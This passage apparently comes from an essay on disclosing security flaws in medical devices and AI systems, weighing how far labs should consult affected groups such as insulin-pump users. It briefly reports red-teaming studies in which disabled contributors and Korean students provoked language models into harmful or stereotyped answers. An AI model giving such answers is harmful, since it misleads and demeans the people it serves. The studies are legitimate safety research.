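Once the lab has a finding, it needs people it can consult in confidence. A few standing advisers, paid and bound to confidentiality, could comment on the draft warning and the publication date. An adviser who wears an affected pump would have to keep the danger from friends with the same pump. The lab should explain this burden before advisers agree, set an end date for the secrecy, and let them publish any disagreement afterwards.

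Organisations can reach people whom the lab can't. In 2019 the chief executive of JDRF, a charity that funds diabetes research, was a looper, so one phone call might have been enough to discover the practice. But JDRF also funded Tidepool, so it had an interest in one of the alternatives. A hospital union may know which staff work beside a robot at night but have no members among the contractor's cleaners.

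| Form | What participants learn | What it can decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews before testing | Which class of device the lab will study | What to test and which losses to consider | Nobody can judge a flaw that hasn't been found |
| Standing advisers | The flaw itself | Changes to the warning, its timing and the details withheld | A small group that the lab selects |
| Patient or worker organisations | A general scenario, or the flaw under embargo | What help members need and how to reach them | Leaders may differ from members |
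| Public hearings | Nothing secret | General rules for future cases | Too slow and too open for a new flaw |

In the first and last cases, the lab can commit in advance to following the result. An organisation or an adviser has no power over a publication unless the lab grants it, so the lab should state in writing which decisions it is willing to change.

### The FDA's 2019 patient hearing

On the day it warned about the pumps, the FDA signed the notice of a public hearing on how to tell patients about such risks. The hearing took place on 10 September, too late to affect the recall. According to the FDA's *Patient Engagement Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2019), members of the public could apply to speak in a 90-minute session, and the committee's recommendations would not bind the FDA. Abernethy and Schwartz, in *Balancing Patient Engagement and Awareness with Medical Device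 Cybersecurity*, describe the committee as the FDA's only advisory committee made up entirely of patients, carers and representatives of patient organisations.

Patients' clearest message was that they wanted to hear about a vulnerability even before a fix existed. Brennan (2019), in *CDRH Committee Discusses Challenges in Communicating Cybersecurity Concerns*, notes that the FDA had usually disclosed such problems when an update was ready. Patients argued that they could watch for signs of harm and report them. They also thought manufacturers should bring them the information rather than leave them to search for it. This contradicts the assumption in Scenario A, the invented case of the unrepairable implant, that most patients would rather not know.

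Participants at the hearing did not agree on who should tell patients or how much to disclose. Some thought doctors should not deliver the news, while others wanted manufacturers to do it. Some wanted every known risk disclosed before a patient received a device, but others wanted disclosure to depend on the device. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Risks in Medical Devices Discussed at Recent FDA Meeting* (2019) reports that the committee also recognised that attackers might learn of a vulnerability from the media. Among other things, the committee suggested using the identifying codes on devices to warn the people who had them.

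The FDA later drew on the hearing for its voluntary advice on writing warnings. A lab could hold a similar meeting each year to ask patients whether they want early warnings in general, without revealing any particular flaw.

### Affected groups in AI testing

Some AI researchers already involve the people whom a system may harm. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft developed tests for harm to disabled people. More than 100 disabled people took part in five online workshops, and disabled contributors could veto any proposed category of harm that they didn't find meaningful. Participants identified four ways of provoking harmful answers, such as asking a question from an employer's point of view.

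Involving affected people changed what the team tested. The 175 prompts included ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, as well as hostile prompts. One model answered such a question with advice to touch the hot pan. Harmful responses made up 13.9% of the answers to ordinary questions, and a test that looked only for insults or slurs would have missed most of them.

The study also shows how hard it is to speak for a group. Four evaluators with experience of disability judged 525 answers. Two of them judged each answer, and they disagreed on 143 (27.2%). They agreed least on whether answers expressed pity and whether they ignored a person's disability. A fifth evaluator, chosen for experience in testing AI, settled the disputes and judged 57 of the answers harmful. The four evaluators' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but the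 team listed no one with experience of deafness, although some prompts concerned it.

Participation can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 people from South Korea's less prestigious regional universities to provoke language models into repeating stereotypes about them. Participants used their experience of discrimination to expose bias and felt more able to protect their community, but they also experienced stress and had negative thoughts about their group. The researchers had screened applicants for signs of trauma, excluded seven and given them information about counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and a lab that makes money from its findings could afford to pay more.

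Organisations can influence research before anyone tests a system. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) credits 19 disability organisations with shaping the questions and design of its survey on AI. The American Foundation for the Blind reports that 74% of blind and low-vision participants considered the development of self-driving cars somewhat or extremely important, compared with 42% of participants without disabilities. A lab that finds a flaw in such a car should therefore ask blind passengers what they would do if the service stopped, because they may not be able to drive themselves as sighted passengers could.

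### Objections to consultation

Consulting affected people can leak the flaw. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the invented figure used earlier, six advisers would add a chance of about 6%. That may be too much for a flaw that could kill thousands of people, but a lab that has already told 50 companies can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to exclude six patients. Patients have at least as much reason to keep quiet as companies do, because an attacker would be using the flaw against them. When even six advisers are too many, the lab can rely on interviews it held before testing. Secrecy was an especially weak reason not to consult patients about the Medtronic pumps, because the first public reports of the weakness appeared in 2011, according to Diabettech.

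The people a lab consults may not be typical of the people affected. Loopers who post in forums tend to be technically confident and able to pay for their own equipment. Many of the 4,000 patients whom Medtronic identified may never have heard of looping and may have wanted a newer pump. This matters less when the lab only wants to learn how people use the pump, since one looper is enough to show that looping exists. Finding out how many patients would rather keep the old pump would take a proper sample. A lab should therefore recruit people who use the system in different ways, and report their disagreements without claiming that "the community" has a view. If it consults nobody, it will still have to decide what patients want, but only by guessing.

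Delaying publication leaves other people exposed. In the earlier example, silence led to 10 expected injuries. If those were spread evenly over a year, a two-week consultation would add about 0.4. The consultation would be worthwhile if it prevented more injuries than that, for instance by stopping patients from giving up a useful device. The lab can usually avoid the extra delay by consulting people during the 90 days when the maker is working on a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the lab should warn people at once and consult them about the follow-up notice.

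A group may also prefer secrecy that endangers outsiders. People who depend on a self-driving car might want a lab to stay quiet about a flaw in it, but pedestrians would share the risk. The loopers' preference deserves more weight because an attack on a pump mainly harms its wearer. But a looper can accept the risk only for himself. Someone who follows a doctor's instructions for using the same pump has a separate right to decide whether to accept the risk, and can't do so without a warning. The lab should listen to a group's reasons for secrecy and then check who else would bear the risk.

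### Being heard, delaying and vetoing

Affected people are heard only if they can still influence the lab's decision. This means the lab asks what they think, considers it, and gives its reasons if it decides otherwise. The case for this is strong because affected people know things the lab doesn't and the decision may change their lives. The weaker version of the all-affected principle requires only this kind of consultation. Unless an emergency leaves no time, a lab should therefore hear from people who face serious harm or who depend on the system.

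With a power to delay, advisers could hold up publication for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, if they could name a harm that the delay would prevent. Looping volunteers might have used two weeks to check whether their software needed changing. The power should cover the attack method and the detailed paper, but not an urgent warning, and it should end if attackers begin using the flaw. The arguments support this power for people who could suffer severe harm and have no easy substitute for the system. Allowing only one delay per disclosure would prevent several groups from holding up publication for months with successive delays.

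A veto would let a group block publication, and withholding a warning also exposes people to harm. If six groups each had a veto and an independent 20% chance of using it, the lab could publish only about 26% of the time. But a group has a good claim to a veto over material that belongs to its members, such as a patient's story or recordings from someone's home. *DisaBench* gave disabled contributors a veto over categories of harm. This is easier to defend than a veto over warnings, although it could still exclude a harm that matters to a minority.

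With the Medtronic pumps, loopers could reasonably have asked the lab to explain how the recall would affect them, to wait before releasing attack code and to press for a secure replacement. They had no right to stop the lab from warning other patients. Medtronic's *Urgent* (2023) notified pump users again in January of that year, three and a half years after the first letter. Some users may have kept their pumps because they looped, and others because the first warning never reached them.
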